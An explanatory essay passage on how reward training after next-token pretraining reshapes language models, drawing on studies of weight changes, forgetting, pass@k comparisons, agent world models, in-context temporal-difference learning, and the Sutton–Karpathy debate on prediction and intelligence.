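Prediction alone can also fail where adding reward succeeds. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes networks trained to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd number of ones. When few training examples spelled out the intermediate steps, networks trained only on prediction failed on new strings. Networks that were then trained with a reward for the right answer learned the task.

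### What reward changes in a pretrained model

Trainers often limit how far reward can move a model from its pretrained distribution. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best new probability of an answer y is proportional to

q(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

where q(y) is the pretrained probability, r(y) is the reward, and λ sets how strongly training holds the model back. If A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, only B earns a reward of 1, and λ is 1, then B's probability rises to 64 percent. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) accordingly describes reward training as reweighting the pretrained distribution. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but a very improbable one can become common.

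The changes to the network's weights also look small. In 2025, Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed. Retraining just those weights gave nearly the same model. Later that year, Hanqing Zhu and colleagues argued that the way computers store weights makes the share that changed look smaller than it is. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored number unchanged, so a count of altered weights misses many small updates. Zhu's team still found that the changes from reinforcement learning were consistently concentrated in certain regions of the network.

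Reward training seems to erase little of what a model could already do. Bansal and colleagues found that training on worked solutions lowered their models' average score on six benchmarks unrelated to math by 4 to 8 points, while training on reward left it almost unchanged. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this happens because a model trained on reward learns from its own attempts, which favors solutions close to what it already does, while worked solutions can pull it toward someone else's way of writing. Across their experiments, models forgot more the further their output on the new task had moved from its original distribution.

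A model's benchmark score can stay stable while its probabilities get worse. If its confidence in answer A rises from 60 to 99 percent, for example, its preferred answer is still A. A model can therefore have the poor perplexities that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured and still show little forgetting on benchmarks. Anyone who claims that reward preserves a predictor has to specify whether they mean its benchmark scores or its probabilities.

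### New reasoning or better use of old abilities

Language models trained on reward solve many problems that their pretrained versions usually fail. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this ability was new by giving both versions many attempts at each problem. The reward-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. By this measure, training on reward had made the models more likely to produce some solutions they could already find and less likely to produce others.

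Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reward training depends on the training that precedes it. When they trained a model on worked solutions and then on reward, the second stage raised its success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 32, as Yue's result would suggest. When they applied reward directly to the pretrained model, both success rates rose.

This is good evidence that reward doesn't always narrow a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that the additional solutions were entirely new. Solutions that don't appear in 32 attempts may be rare rather than absent. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has a 48 percent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 256.

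Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning depend little on which answers are rewarded. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, discusses experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen 2.5 models at math but helped other model families little or not at all. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have drawn on something Qwen had already learned. This is a good reason to test claims about gains from reinforcement learning on more than one model family.

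*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, on block-stacking puzzles whose actions had misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". As the model reasoned, its activations for the same action under different names became more alike. Copying these later activations into an early stage of reasoning raised accuracy from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, so the model uses them.

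The researchers then had the pretrained model read the reasoning that QwQ had written. Its activations changed much as QwQ's had, only slightly more slowly. Reward seems to have taught QwQ to write long reasoning that uses an ability it already had. The comparison covers one kind of puzzle and one pair of models, but it suggests that the mechanism for tracking a new set of actions came from training on prediction.

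### Learning what the environment will do

Predicting text written by people is different from predicting the results of one's own actions. When a language agent calls a tool or clicks a link, reinforcement learning usually trains it only on the tokens it wrote, not on the response. If the agent gets better at predicting responses, it does so because this helps it earn reward.

Researchers can also train this ability directly. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes language agents that learn from their own interactions without a reward. In one version, an agent tries actions and learns to predict the text of the state that follows each one. This is ordinary next-token prediction, but it trains a world model in the strict sense because the predictions depend on the agent's actions. Researchers can then train the agent further with reinforcement learning.

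A 2025 system called VAGEN instead uses reward to train agents to predict. The agents see images, describe the current state in words and predict the next state before acting. Another language model judges the descriptions and predictions, and accurate ones earn extra reward. The average score of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 0.21 to 0.82 across five kinds of task, although the ordinary reward for completing the tasks also contributed.

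Training a network on actions can teach it something about their consequences, even when it isn't trained to predict them. OpenVLA is a large network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how a robot's scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes that read OpenVLA's intermediate activations did better than probes limited to its representation of the input, which suggests that the network had computed something about the coming change.

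The paper presents this as a result about reinforcement learning, but OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and never received a reward. The probes may also have picked up the robot's intended movement, since a network that is about to move an arm left has much of the information needed to predict where the arm will be. The probe results are evidence of a predictive model in the broad sense. A stricter test would check what the network predicts after movements it would not choose.

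### Reward learning inside a predictor

Conversely, networks trained to predict can acquire mechanisms for learning from reward. In 2025, Can Demircan and colleagues reported that the language model Llama 3 70B could learn simple decision tasks from a record of earlier choices and rewards in its input. Its weights stayed fixed, so the learning took place in its activations.

A sparse autoencoder broke the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features closely followed the values of actions, and others followed the temporal difference error δ. Evidence of the third grade came from suppressing the error features, which made the model's choices worse and its later value features less accurate.

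In another task without rewards, the model saw a sequence of items and had to predict the next one. Its features resembled a successor representation, a table of how often each state is expected to follow another. Temporal difference learning can build such a table by predicting future states instead of future reward.

Here the network was trained to predict text, and it learned to learn from reward because doing so improved its predictions. Text contains many accounts of people and animals learning from success and failure, and a network that can reproduce this learning will predict such text better. This explanation is plausible, though the experiments didn't identify which training text was responsible. The experiments also show that it is risky to infer a network's objective from its internals, because a network that has never received a reward can develop an error signal for reward.

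### Sutton and Karpathy on what prediction provides

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a poor foundation for intelligence. He thinks intelligence requires a goal in the outside world, and predicting the next token isn't one because it doesn't change anything. He also denies that language models have a real model of the world. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they don't learn when events surprise them.

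Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, and called next-token prediction a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The derivation by Wu and colleagues makes this precise, but it addresses only part of Sutton's objection. In pretraining, the next context comes from the existing text whatever the model predicts, whereas a forager changes its own situation when it picks a patch bare.

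Sutton's claim about world models seems too strong as a general statement about prediction, since Othello-GPT learned to track a board from lists of moves, and text describes the results of many actions. His distinction is still useful because a model can learn from text what people report will follow an action without learning what follows its own actions. Training on environment responses is meant to close that gap. Reinforcement learning on tasks also gives a model something like a goal, though Sutton distinguishes solving math problems from learning how the physical world behaves.

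Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, responded to Sutton in October 2025 by pointing out that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours, which it could hardly have learned by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a network a useful starting point without rerunning natural selection. He compares language models to ghosts that imitate what people have written, and doesn't think they resemble animals.

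Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Zador's point that a genome is too small to list a large brain's connections supports this objection. Karpathy answered that pretraining stores facts and also develops general procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the stored facts sometimes hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them while keeping the procedures.

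The analogy between a newborn animal and a pretrained model holds best at the start of reward learning, when both already have abilities that make early success likely enough for reward to teach them something. But they acquired those abilities differently. Natural selection kept whatever wiring helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, so accurate prediction survived only where it helped them do so. Pretraining instead optimizes the prediction of every token, including those that will never matter to any task the model later performs.
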